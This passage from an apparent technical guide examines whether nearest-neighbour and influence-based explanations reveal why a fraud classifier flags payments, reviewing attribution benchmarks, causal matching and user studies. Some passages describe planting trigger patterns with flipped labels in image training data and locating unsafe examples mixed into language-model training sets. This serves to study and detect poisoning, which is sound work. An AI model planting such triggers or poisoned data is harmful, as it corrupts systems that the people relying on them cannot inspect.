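An example's influence can also appear only after another example is removed. Removing the fraud at 8 from the original training set does not change the score. But if the fraud at 6 is already missing, removing the one at 8 lowers the score from 1.03 to 0.74. Removing both frauds changes the score by −1.31, while their separate effects add up to −1.02.

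Most methods score a group by adding up its members' scores. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, point out that this overcounts near-duplicates. They instead score a group by how much more uncertain the prediction would be without it, and they build the group one example at a time, so that a near-duplicate of an example already in the group adds little. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) warns that influence functions may make the opposite error and miss a set of training sentences whose effect shows only when the whole set is removed. So an influence near zero for payment A doesn't mean the classifier would have given the same score if it had never seen payments like A.

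### What happens when examples are removed

Bae and colleagues compared several methods' estimates with the results of retraining. When they removed only one training example, the correlation dropped sharply for every method, probably because one example's effect is smaller than the random variation between training runs. In most experiments, researchers therefore remove many examples at once. They rank the training examples for one test case, delete the top-ranked ones, retrain, and check whether the new classifier gets the test case wrong.

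The best results for similarity come from Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*. They explained a small network's predictions for 100 photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They measured similarity with the embedding of a separate network trained on the same set without labels (self-supervised learning), and compared this approach with two methods designed to estimate influence. Datamodels trains thousands of networks on random halves of the data, then fits a linear formula that predicts a test image's result from which training images were included. TRAK treats the network as linear in its parameters near the end of training and averages its estimates over several networks.

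| Ranking | Misclassified after removing fewer than 500 images | Misclassified after removing up to 1,280 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised similarity, one network | 23% | 55% |
| TRAK, 20 networks | 16% | 28% |
| Datamodels, 10,000 networks | 23% | 31% |

Singla and colleagues claim this advantage only over these smaller versions of TRAK and Datamodels. Datamodels did better than similarity when it used 300,000 networks. When they changed training labels instead of removing images, similarity did almost as well as that version. Changing fewer than 30 labels chosen by similarity was enough to change the prediction for 47% of the photographs, compared with 50% for Datamodels. On ImageNet, removing fewer than 130 of about 1.3 million images was enough to change the prediction for 16 of 30 test photographs.

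A case's neighbours, as a group, can strongly influence its prediction, but this is weak evidence that the examples on the bank's list caused its classifier's prediction. The embedding came from a separate network, and embeddings from a network trained on labels, like the bank's classifier, did worse. The ranking also included only images of the test photograph's own class. It did worse when it included every class, which is closer to an unfiltered list of frauds and legitimate payments. Above all, removing 500 images, a tenth of a CIFAR-10 class, was not enough to change the prediction for 77% of the photographs, so removing five examples would probably change little.

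The same ranking also worked well for a network with a different design, although Singla and colleagues had calculated it without using either network. It seems to identify the data that almost any classifier would need for a given picture, rather than something specific to the classifier that made the prediction.

Results are similar for image generators. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) removed training images chosen by different methods, then tested whether the retrained generator could still produce a given picture. With 4,000 images removed, similarity in the embedding of DINO, a self-supervised network, beat most influence methods. Similarity between raw pixels did badly. A method designed for the task beat both similarity and influence functions at every number of images removed.

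### Where similarity does worse

*TRAK* (2023), which introduced the method of that name, describes two experiments in which neighbours did much worse. One used a model that learns to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings. Removing the 400 training pairs with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the data, lowered the cosine similarity between a photograph and its caption by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in the model's own embedding lowered it by 0.11. For one photograph, the nearest neighbour had a negative TRAK score, meaning it was estimated to make the right match harder to learn.

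The other experiment traced facts that a small language model had learned from a set of abstracts. Other researchers had already marked which abstracts stated each fact. A keyword search found these abstracts much better than TRAK did. The experiment then removed different sets of abstracts, retrained the model, and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell:

| Abstracts removed | Fall in accuracy |
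|---|---|
| Highest TRAK scores | 34% |
| Most similar by keyword search | 10% |
| All those marked as stating the fact | 12% |

The last row is surprising because the model could still answer most of the questions after losing every abstract marked as containing the answer. Something else must have contributed to its answers. Text that a reader would accept as evidence for an answer can be quite different from the text the model learned it from.

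Two tests of similarity in the classifier's own last hidden layer are closer to the bank's situation. Bae and colleagues removed top-ranked training examples in three image classification tasks and one text classification task. Removing the examples ranked highest by their own method, which follows an example's effect through several saved stages of training, changed more predictions than removing those ranked highest by last-layer similarity or the other methods. In 2026 Tailor and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of clothes, small photographs and pairs of sentences, considering only training examples with the query's label. Last-layer similarity was not the strongest existing method on any of the three.

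### Recent tests on language models

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on several tasks for language models and found that none was best at everything. In one task, each method had to find fewer than 100 unsafe training examples mixed into 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, some harmless examples resembled the unsafe ones in style but contained safe answers, such as refusals. In another task, the methods had to find the training text behind a fact. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in that text so that matching words would no longer reveal the answer. The table shows results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters. The scores for unsafe examples are areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and the scores for facts are the share of relevant texts in the top 50.

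| Method | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples among safe look-alikes | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 |
| LESS (estimated influence) | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 |
| Shared words | not tested | not tested | 0.313 |

Similarity scored best or nearly best in every column, but its scores fell the most when look-alikes were present. An unsafe answer and a refusal to the same request are close together in the embedding, although training on them has opposite effects on the model. The same is true of payments A and B on the bank's screen. With a smaller model of one billion parameters, similarity scored only 0.376 on facts, against 0.500 for LESS.

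These scores measure how well a method finds examples that someone has labeled relevant. The experiment with abstracts showed that those examples can differ from the causes. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that such benchmarks conflict, since keyword search beats gradient methods on some and loses to them on others. Methods with similar scores can also rank examples differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* reports little agreement between methods based on gradients, internal states and surface similarity. It suggests that they perform alike because they agree on which documents matter relative to others, not because they rank the whole training set the same way.

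### How far to trust influence estimates

The bank could list the payments with the highest estimated influence instead of the nearest neighbours. That would at least try to identify the causes of the prediction, but the estimates have serious problems of their own.

An example's influence can change from one training run to the next because training a network involves random choices, such as its starting parameters and the order of the examples. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, warn that an example can look critical in one run and irrelevant in another. They propose treating influence as a hypothesis test that accounts for this randomness. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) adds that small changes to the training data, such as a little noise or a few missing examples, can also considerably reorder the ranking of examples by influence.

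Different estimates of influence also disagree. On CIFAR-10, *TRAK* compared several methods with Datamodels, which is the most thorough of them but takes the most computation. The rank correlation was 0.03 or less for influence functions and two other gradient methods, and 0.26 for TRAK with 100 networks, which is still low for a tool meant to identify individual causes.

For language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting examples. Checking the estimates takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* trained 270 small language models with different groups of sentences removed, but notes that its check doesn't show that the estimates predict how large an effect will be.

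Influence functions also assume that the final parameters are the best ones for all the training data together. This may not hold for a bank that updates its classifier every month. If the bank trains on last year's payments and then continues with this month's, the network may fit the older payments less well. Bae and colleagues tested this situation by training networks on one set of images and then another. Their method, which can treat each stage separately, was better at predicting the effect of removing images from the first stage.

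Even a correct influence estimate only identifies a training example that affected the prediction. It doesn't show what the classifier learned from that example. *Under the Influence* (2026) makes this point about language models, explaining that a training example may score highly because it shares a different feature with the query, one that tends to occur alongside the feature of interest.

### When the visible similarity is not the reason

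Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients who are too ill to walk, and the machine prints a small mark in the corner of every image. Most of the marked images show pneumonia, so a classifier can do well by relying on the mark. For a new marked image, the five nearest training examples might all show cloudy lungs and have the diagnosis "pneumonia". The classifier might have given the same answer for a marked image of healthy lungs, although a radiologist would reasonably conclude from these examples that it had responded to the clouding.

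More neighbours of the same kind wouldn't help, because the mark and the clouding occur together in all of them. The radiologist needs to see how the classifier treats images that have one without the other. The bank could have the same problem if most of its foreign frauds had passed through one payment processor. The analyst would see that A and C were large payments to foreign shops at night, while the classifier might be relying mainly on the processor's code, which the screen doesn't show.

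Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, try to find out which part of a training example matters. They start with a linear model that has two input fields and learns the rule y = x₁ + x₂. All but one of its training examples have a zero in the second field. The exception is (0, c). For a query at (0, t), the model predicts

t × c² / (c² + λ)

where λ is the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. With c = 3, t = 1 and λ = 1, the prediction is 0.9. All of it comes from the example at (0, 3), and specifically from that example's second field. A training example at (0.1, 0) would be about half as far from the query but would contribute nothing.

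One method for image classifiers ranks the training images by gradient cosine, then calculates how much a small change to each pixel of a training image would change its score, producing a map of the pixels that matter for one query. To test the maps, researchers kept only the highest-scoring 20% of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with an average colour, and trained the network for one more step on the altered image. The loss on the query fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% instead. The advantage was no longer statistically significant once they kept 70% of the pixels. This is good evidence that the maps locate something useful, but a single extra step is weak evidence of what the network would have learned if those pixels had been missing from the original training.

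They also trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after planting a shortcut, a red square in the corner of the training pictures of sheep. The network learned to look for the square and often mistook sheep without one for cows. Grad-CAM, a common method for highlighting the important regions of a query image, highlighted the sheep and could hardly have revealed the problem, because the query had no square. The top-ranked training images, however, were sheep with red squares, and the pixel maps highlighted the squares.

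Training examples can therefore expose a shortcut that an explanation of the query alone would miss. But if every training picture of a sheep had a square, even a badly ranked list of sheep would have shown it. The pixel maps are the more impressive part of the result. In a further test, as Bacha and George added the square to more of the pictures, the network became worse at recognising ordinary sheep and the square became more important in the maps.

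Tailor and colleagues planted a less obvious shortcut in CIFAR-10. They put a small black-and-white pattern, three pixels by three, in the corner of 50 training pictures from each class and gave those pictures the label of another class. The network then mislabelled nearly every test picture that had the pattern. For each of these test pictures, they checked how many of the 50 responsible training pictures appeared in the top 50:

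| Ranking | Share found |
|---|---|
| Tailor and colleagues' measure of lost information | 100% |
| Last-layer similarity | 98.5% |
| Influence functions | 5.8% |
| Random choice | 1.1% |
| TRAK | 0.9% |

Here similarity found the causes and the influence estimates missed almost all of them. Yolcu and colleagues got a similar result with altered images of digits, where influence functions never ranked an altered image first. Redundancy may be part of the explanation. If one of 50 pictures with the same pattern were removed, the network would probably still learn the pattern from the other 49, so each picture's influence could be close to zero even though the group was entirely responsible.

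That is a real strength of neighbours, but even with the right pictures retrieved, someone still has to notice nine pixels in the corner. Tailor and colleagues didn't test whether people would. No one could notice a payment processor's code that doesn't appear on the screen.

### When past outcomes seem to recommend an action

The analyst also has to decide whether to block the card. Suppose the bank looks up 200 past payments similar to the new one. Analysts blocked the card in 100 of these cases and left it active in the other 100. Within a week, 25% of the customers with blocked cards had lost money to further fraud on the same account, compared with 20% of the others, so blocking the card appears to make further losses more likely.

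The likelier explanation is that analysts blocked the cards that worried them most. One warning sign is a series of declined attempts just before the payment. Splitting the 200 cases by that sign reverses the result:

| Declined attempts beforehand | Blocked | Later losses | Not blocked | Later losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| No | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
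| All cases | 100 | 25 (25%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

Losses were half as common after blocking in both groups. All 200 payments were "similar" by the bank's distance, but the distance gave too little weight to a field that affected both the analysts' decisions and the losses. (The outcome here is a later loss because the bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraud.)

Statisticians make such comparisons with a method called matching. For each case in which someone took the action, they find a similar case in which nobody did, compare the two outcomes, and average the differences. The bank's list also uses nearest neighbours, but it takes whichever payments are closest, so it may contain five payments whose cards analysts blocked and none whose cards they left active.

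Matching also needs assumptions that an ordinary list of similar cases does not. The most demanding, which the data can't prove, is that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If an analyst blocked a card because the customer sounded confused on the phone, and nobody wrote that down, no distance measure can take it into account.

The records must also include comparable cards that were blocked and that were left active. If the bank blocks every card with a score above 0.9, its records can't show what happens when it leaves such a card active. The match should use only facts from before the decision, because a later fact, such as a customer's complaint, may be a result of the block. The action must also be the same in each case, so a two-hour hold and a permanent block should not count as one action. Finally, blocking one card must not change what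 happens to another. A thief with 50 stolen card numbers may respond to a block by using the next number, which moves the fraud from one customer to another.

Measuring distance in the classifier's embedding is risky for this purpose. Training favors information that predicts the fraud label, so the embedding may drop a field that affected both the analysts' decisions and the later losses but added little to the prediction. An alternative is to match cases on the propensity score, the estimated probability that a case would receive the action, given its record. In the table, this is 0.8 for payments with declined attempts and 0.2 for the rest. Among cases with the same propensity score, those with and without the action have, on average, the same mix of recorded characteristics, though unrecorded characteristics can still differ.

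The classifier's predictions can't show how a block would affect the customer's losses either. The new payment would have scored 0.46 at a domestic shop, but that score only shows how the classifier would respond to a different record.

### A test for each reading

To test whether the neighbours produced the score, the bank should remove them as a group, along with any near-duplicates, and retrain perhaps ten times with different random starting points. It should then compare the average score with that of ten classifiers trained on everything. As a control, it should also repeat the test with the same number of randomly chosen payments with the same labels removed instead. If the score varies between ordinary training runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference between two averages of ten has a standard error of about 0.013, so a change of less than about 0.03 would be hard to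 distinguish from chance. The bank can't run this test for every alert, but it can for a sample. If removing neighbours has no more effect than removing random payments, the bank must not suggest on screen that the neighbours led to the score.

The bank can test whether a shared feature is the reason by changing that feature in the new payment and leaving everything else alone. Changing the shop's country lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.46, so the country matters to the classifier. If changing only the processor's code lowered the score to 0.30, the code would matter more, and the main reason would be missing from the screen. To find a shortcut that nobody has thought of, the bank can look for a field that the nearest frauds share but the screen omits, then run the same test on it. To show that the classifier learned the shortcut from particular training examples, the bank would also need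 to erase the feature from those examples and retrain.

To test whether an action works, the bank should randomise it. Among alerts where it would be acceptable either to block the card or to leave it active, the bank can block a random half of the cards and compare later losses. If blocking cut the loss rate from 10% to 5%, the bank would need about 430 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Where it can't randomise, it can use matching and then check an outcome that the block could not have changed, such as losses in the week before the payment. If customers with blocked cards had already lost more than their matches, the groups differ in some way that the matching didn't account for.

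## Testing whether analysts decide better

The bank can check every distance, weight and label on the analyst's screen and still not know whether the screen leads to better decisions. Researchers often haven't answered that question either. Dodge pointed out in 2022 that Keane and Kenny had surveyed 1,102 papers on explaining predictions with examples and found fewer than five that had adequately tested the idea on users. Newer experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because they compared different things.

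### What a test has to compare

If analysts start seeing the fraud score and the list of neighbours on the same day and their decisions improve, the score alone might account for the improvement. To find out, the bank needs to compare analysts who see only that the classifier has flagged the payment, analysts who also see the score, and analysts who see the flag, the score and the neighbours.

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) has a similar design. Six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, either unaided, with a classifier's prediction, or with the prediction and an explanation. The predictions made them more accurate. Adding the explanations, which did not use similar cases, improved accuracy little further but shortened the time per decision. Comparing only unaided doctors with doctors who had both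 the prediction and the explanation would not have shown that most of the accuracy gain came from the predictions.

The bank could also show some analysts the score and five past payments chosen at random. If those analysts do as well as the ones who see neighbours, choosing similar payments doesn't help. This could easily happen, because random examples helped people more than an ordinary network's nearest neighbours did in the butterfly experiment by Liu and colleagues.

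Studies need to report analysts' accuracy separately for correct and wrong predictions. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammograms, radiologists reached the correct diagnosis 78% of the time when the software's suggestion was correct, and an incorrect diagnosis 72% of the time when the suggestion was incorrect. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference, and it would also depend on how many suggestions were wrong, as in the bird experiment with rival species.

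Every payment in a fraud analyst's queue is one that the classifier has flagged, so a correct prediction is a fraud and a wrong prediction is a false alarm. Suppose a test at the bank gave these results:

| | Score only | Score and neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds that analysts block | 90% | 86% |
| False alarms that analysts clear | 60% | 68% |
| Accuracy if 25% of alerts are fraud | 67.5% | 72.5% |
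| Accuracy if 75% of alerts are fraud | 82.5% | 81.5% |

Seeing the neighbours makes these analysts more willing to clear a payment. That raises their accuracy if fraud is uncommon among the alerts and lowers it if fraud is common, so the test should use the bank's usual share of fraud, or reweight the results to match it. Reweighting is the weaker option because analysts may become more suspicious when they see fraud often, which reweighting would not correct.

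Accuracy can be misleading even when it is calculated for the right share of fraud, because it counts all errors equally. In 1,000 alerts, of which 250 are fraud, the analysts who see neighbours would miss 10 more frauds and needlessly block 60 fewer cards, so they would make 50 fewer errors overall. But if a missed fraud costs the bank €900 and a needless block costs €50, the extra missed frauds would cost it €9,000, while the avoided blocks would save it €3,000.

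The bank also has to decide whether analysts should judge each payment before they see the score. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) describe the trade-off in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Asking analysts first gives a baseline and shows which decisions the prediction changed. But few people work that way, and someone who has just committed to an answer may be less inclined to follow the prediction.

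If every decision were independent, the bank would need about 560 false alarms per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 68% in the share that analysts clear. But some analysts are stricter than others, so decisions by the same analyst are correlated. If that correlation is 0.05 and each analyst judges 40 false alarms, the bank would need about 1,650 decisions from 42 analysts per display.

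A bank with fewer analysts can have each of them use both displays in random order, with different alerts for each display, which removes most of the effect of differences between people. Each alert should appear with neighbours for some analysts and without them for others, so that neither display gets the easier alerts. The bank can use old alerts with known outcomes, provided the case base excludes those payments and any later ones.

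### The fraud-alert study

*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* comes closest to the bank's situation, but most of its evidence comes from a simulated analyst. The researchers used real fraud data from a major Dutch bank and three public datasets, on incomes, speech sounds and customers who cancel a service. They split each dataset into three parts, trained a random forest on the first, and built the case base from the first and second. They treated the third part as new cases arriving after deployment, and every case in it that the forest classified as positive became an alert.

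The simulated analyst's confidence in an alert was the vote of the alert's neighbours, weighted by inverse distance. The researchers used mean average precision to compare how well this confidence and the forest's confidence ranked the alerts. The measure is higher when true positives are nearer the top. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a ranking with the only two frauds in first and fourth place has an average precision of 0.75, the average of 1/1 and 2/4.

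The simulated analyst mostly ranked alerts better than the forest did on the fraud, speech-sound and cancellation data. It ranked them worse on the income data, except within a narrow range of neighbour counts. Ignoring the distances always gave the worst ranking.

On the fraud data and the speech sounds, the simulated analyst typically needed at least 20 or so neighbours to beat the forest. The researchers concluded that showing an analyst only the most similar case, as Nugent and Cunningham had proposed, may not provide enough evidence. The five payments on the bank's screen may also be too few, which is another reason to put a summary of the nearest 75 beside them.

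These results suggest that neighbours can contain information that the forest's score leaves out, but are weak evidence of how real analysts would decide. The simulated analyst calculates its vote exactly from as many as 500 neighbours, and never uses the score or any knowledge of fraud. In effect, the experiment compares a nearest-neighbour classifier with a random forest. A real analyst shown the same neighbours might notice only the closest one.

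Only four real fraud analysts took part, all from the Dutch bank Rabobank. Each thought aloud while using a dashboard that showed the model's confidence, a SHAP explanation and a plot of the neighbours, then filled in a short survey. They found the dashboard useful and easy to use. The researchers did not measure whether the analysts' decisions were correct, and no analysts worked without the neighbours for comparison. The study therefore can't show that the neighbours prevent mistakes, though such sessions can reveal usability problems like a confusing label or a missing button. An earlier user study by the same group had suggested that SHAP explanations alone did not improve decisions about alerts.

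### Familiar objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested how well people judge a classifier's predictions when shown similar training examples. Each participant accepted or rejected the predicted labels of 30 photographs. About half of the 320 lay participants judged photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 kinds of object and animal, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. One group saw only the classifier's confidence score. Others also saw either the three nearest training photographs of the predicted class or a map of the pixels that mattered to the prediction. Between 30 and 35 participants per dataset saw each display.

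| | ImageNet, confidence only | ImageNet, with neighbours | Dogs, confidence only | Dogs, with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all photographs | 72.44% | 76.08% | 61.71% | 57.20% |
| Correct predictions accepted | 85.62% | 89.28% | 75.14% | 79.56% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 60.80% | 63.33% | 41.71% | 33.01% |

The last two rows leave out photographs that the researchers had altered slightly to fool the classifier. On ImageNet, the neighbours helped people judge both correct and wrong predictions. On dogs, they made people accept more of the classifier's predictions, including more of its mistakes.

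The overall figures for dogs make the neighbours look worse than they would be in normal use. The classifier got every altered photograph wrong, and these made up a third of the test, bringing the share of wrong predictions to two-thirds. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match how often each kind occurs in the dataset, people with neighbours had the highest accuracy on dogs, 82.88%.

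Most of this reversal comes from easy cases. The classifier was right and confident on about 71% of the dog photographs. People who saw neighbours accepted 97% of those predictions, while people who saw only the confidence score accepted 87%. That difference alone adds more than seven percentage points to overall accuracy. A bank whose classifier was usually right might therefore see better decisions overall, even as its analysts became worse at catching the classifier's errors.

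For comparison, a rule that accepted any prediction with a confidence of at least 50% was 81.14% accurate on dogs. People who were shown neighbours did better by less than two points, but the two figures cover somewhat different photographs because the reweighted estimate leaves out some ranges of confidence. The gap is therefore not strong evidence that people improved on the rule.

Before every question, all participants, including the control group, read a definition of the predicted class and saw three typical training photographs of it. The experiment therefore measured how much the three nearest photographs help someone who has already seen three typical ones. Neighbours might help more without this preparation.

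Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who used neighbours were 76.67% accurate, and the five who used pixel maps were 68.00%. None of them saw the confidence score alone, so the result doesn't show whether either explanation helped.

Nguyen and colleagues tested neighbours as a built-in explanation in their 2022 follow-up with Taesiri. The classifier predicted the most common label among the 20 nearest training photographs, and participants saw up to five of those photographs, all with the predicted label. On ImageNet, these participants were 75.76% accurate, compared with 81.56% for people who saw an ordinary network's predictions without an explanation. On birds, the figures were 64.75% and 65.50%.

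Each group saw different photographs and a different classifier's mistakes, which may explain part of the gap on ImageNet. The result therefore can't establish that neighbours made decisions worse, but it is a reason not to assume that an explanation will improve decisions because it is faithful to the classifier.

The follow-up also estimated accuracy when the classifier decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest, which is roughly how a fraud queue works. On ImageNet, adding people raised accuracy from 85.95% to 87.24% when they saw neighbours, and from 86.11% to 88.63% when they saw no explanation. On birds, adding people who saw neighbours lowered accuracy from 87.40% to 86.66%. People improve accuracy in this arrangement only if they do better than the classifier on the cases left to them.

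### Showing the classifier's past mistakes

Chen and colleagues used a display much more like the bank's. Some of their 26 participants judged from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the others guessed a person's profession from a biography. For each case, the screen showed the classifier's prediction and the two nearest training examples, whatever their labels. It also showed each example's true label and the classifier's prediction for it.

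Participants first judged 16 cases without help. They later judged the same cases again with the prediction, half of them with neighbours and half with an explanation that showed how much each feature contributed. The classifier was right about 10 of the 16 cases. The counts that Chen and colleagues report work out at these accuracies:

| | Income, prediction correct | Income, prediction wrong | Profession, prediction correct | Profession, prediction wrong |
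|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 73% | 41% | 68% | 47% |
| Prediction and feature contributions | 86% | 18% | 89% | 23% |
| Prediction and neighbours | 91% | 38% | 85% | 49% |

When the classifier was right, people were more accurate with either explanation than they were alone. When it was wrong, their accuracy dropped sharply with feature contributions but stayed about the same with neighbours. Overall, people shown neighbours were about 71% accurate on both tasks, compared with about 60% unaided and 62.5% for the classifier on the same cases.

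Participants who saw neighbours beat the classifier partly because Chen and colleagues deliberately included many cases it got wrong. On ordinary cases, the classifiers were 80.8% accurate for income and 75.4% for professions. If participants responded to correct and wrong predictions at the rates in the table, their accuracy on ordinary cases with neighbours would be 80.7% and 75.8%, almost the same as the classifiers alone. With feature contributions it would still be lower, at about 73% on both tasks.

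The experiment also had no group that saw only the prediction, so it can't show how much the neighbours added. The participants were unusual in that 42% of the 26 called themselves experts in machine learning. Having to think aloud may also have made them read the explanations more carefully than they otherwise would.

Still, the experiment is the clearest evidence of how neighbours can expose an error. Participants saw 78 wrong predictions with neighbours. In 23 of these, the classifier had also been wrong about both neighbours, and participants reached the right answer in 20. They did so in only 14 of the other 55. In this experiment, the classifier was never wrong about both neighbours when its prediction was correct, though this would sometimes happen in a larger one.

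A single misclassified neighbour had no such effect. Participants corrected 5 of 22 wrong predictions when one neighbour was misclassified, and 9 of 33 when none was. An analyst may therefore pay little attention to payment B, the false alarm on the bank's screen, because the classifier was right about A. The screen could instead show the number of false alarms among the nearest 75 payments that the classifier would have flagged.

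As they thought aloud, participants revealed three reasons for overriding a prediction. Some already had a strong opinion, such as one who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot. Some compared the features of the case with those of its neighbours and found evidence against the prediction. Others saw a sign that the classifier was unreliable, usually its mistakes on the neighbours. Participants also learned things from the neighbours that they had not known to look for. One changed a guess from psychologist to teacher after noticing that an organisation in the biography also appeared in a similar one, where the context connected it with teaching.

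### Persuasion and perceived fairness

Examples can also make bad advice more convincing. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) asked healthy volunteers to choose a higher or lower insulin dose for an imaginary diabetes patient, with advice from a fictitious system. Some volunteers saw a rule explaining the advice, some saw an example, and others saw no explanation. The system's rules differed slightly from the correct ones. For instance, planning more than 17 minutes of exercise called for a lower dose, but the system advised a lower dose only above 20 minutes.

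According to the results that Dodge quotes, examples and rules both seemed to persuade people to follow the system's advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so the study did not test neighbours retrieved by software. But van der Waa and colleagues had expected examples to persuade people because examples show the system's past successes, and a bank that showed only correctly flagged frauds would also be showing past successes.

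Other studies measured whether people thought a decision was fair. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared styles of explanation for decisions such as loans and insurance prices. One explanation given to a driver described a similar customer, Claire, aged 38, who had an accident the following year. People who saw several styles side by side considered the basis for a decision less appropriate and less fair when the explanation used similar cases than when it described which changes would alter the outcome. The style made little difference to people who saw only one.

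In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with more than 160 online workers and a real classifier that predicted reoffending. A typical explanation was that the training set contained 10 people identical to the defendant, 6 of whom had reoffended. Participants judged these explanations the least fair of four styles. One participant objected to a comparison with only 22 identical people, just over half of whom had reoffended.

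That is a sensible objection. If 12 of the 22 had reoffended, the 95% confidence interval for the reoffending rate would be about 32% to 76%. And in the 16% of test cases mentioned earlier, the explanation contradicted the prediction. The classifier was only about 67% accurate, so low ratings may have been the right response to weak evidence.

Perceived fairness is a poor guide to whether similar training examples improve decisions, because an explanation that makes a biased classifier seem fair would score higher than one that exposes the bias. Dodge and colleagues partly addressed this by training one version of the classifier on data with a known racial bias and another on data processed to reduce it. A useful explanation should lead people to rate the biased version as less fair, whatever they think of the explanation itself.

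In a user study reported in *Example and Feature importance-based Explanations for Black-box Machine Learning Models* (Adhikari, 2018), participants rated similar examples above both feature importance and no explanation for transparency, sufficient information, competence and confidence, but they were no more willing to accept the system's predictions. A bank should ask its analysts what they think of a display, because they may ignore one they dislike, but it should not use their ratings in place of their results.

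### Doctors and other professionals

Few professionals have taken part in experiments with neighbours, and the results are mixed. Suresh and colleagues' heartbeat study had the most encouraging results: physicians and medical students agreed with fewer wrong predictions when they saw neighbours than when they saw highlighted segments of the heartbeat.

*Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols* had much less encouraging results. Ten participants tried a tool that predicted whether lung cancer would return and explained the prediction by showing other patients who had influenced it. Seven said seeing these patients beside the score confused or misled them, and only three understood the approach. Two recalled that the score had been clear on its own. The patients were influential examples rather than simply similar ones, which is harder to explain.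 But an analyst who doesn't know why five old payments are on the screen could be just as confused.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an experiment in which three groups, 121 participants in total, received a software tool's advice along with figures on its performance, the contribution of each feature, or examples. Sensitivity, the share of infected patients that participants identified, was between 0.60 and 0.62 in all three groups. It was 0.10 when participants used a standard clinical rule instead of the software. The software's advice greatly improved sensitivity, but examples helped no more than performance figures.

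In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, nine radiologists read breast ultrasound scans with the help of a risk score and matching typical cases. They did better than without this help, and the less experienced radiologists gained more. For example, sensitivity rose by 11.3% for junior radiologists on one measure and by 7.6% for senior radiologists on another. But the radiologists saw the score and the matching cases together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

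Experience can also change the kind of mistake people make. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that novices making decisions about tutoring relied too much on AI advice, while experts relied on it too little. Written reasons made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and people spent longer on tasks with AI help than without it. The study used written reasons rather than similar training examples, but a bank should still report results separately for new and experienced analysts, because a display that stops experienced analysts from dismissing good alerts might lead new analysts to accept bad ones.

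### Simulated participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 models the same two tasks that Chen and colleagues had given people. The models made decisions without help, with a prediction and feature contributions, or with a prediction and two neighbours. Kenny and colleagues then checked whether these conditions ranked in the same order of accuracy as they had for people.

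On the income task, all 14 models' rankings of the three conditions by accuracy correlated positively with the human ranking. This is weaker evidence than 14 out of 14 suggests, because a random ranking of three conditions correlates positively half the time, and the models were trained on similar text, so their results are not independent. The human ranking also depends on a very small difference, between 61.1% accuracy without help and 60.6% with feature contributions. A model could reverse those two conditions and still match the only clear human result, that people did best with neighbours. On the biographies, the models were so accurate without help that explanations could add little.

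The paper contains no new human data on whether neighbours improve decisions. Its human data come from a 2023 study of 26 participants by Chen and colleagues. For another comparison, Kenny and colleagues reuse an older experiment on film recommendations, in which nearest-neighbour explanations did best of 21 types. Participants rated how likely they were to see a film, so the experiment measured persuasion, not whether they chose films they would enjoy.

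Kenny and colleagues expect simulated participants to complement user testing rather than replace it. The bank could use a language model to choose between several draft screens, then test the best one with its analysts. The model can't show how much time a tired analyst with 80 alerts left in the queue will spend on the neighbours.

### Why the results differ

Task difficulty explains part of the pattern. Neighbours help people reject a wrong prediction when the error is visible. In a 2021 example from Nguyen and colleagues, the classifier called a bird a lorikeet. Three photographs of lorikeets exposed the mistake because lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that this bird lacked. When the classifier confuses two similar breeds of dog, three photographs of the wrong breed seem to confirm its prediction.

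Fraud alerts are probably more like the dogs. A false alarm is a legitimate payment that looks like fraud to the classifier, so the most similar frauds will often look like a good match to the analyst too. The neighbours' outcomes then matter more than their appearance.

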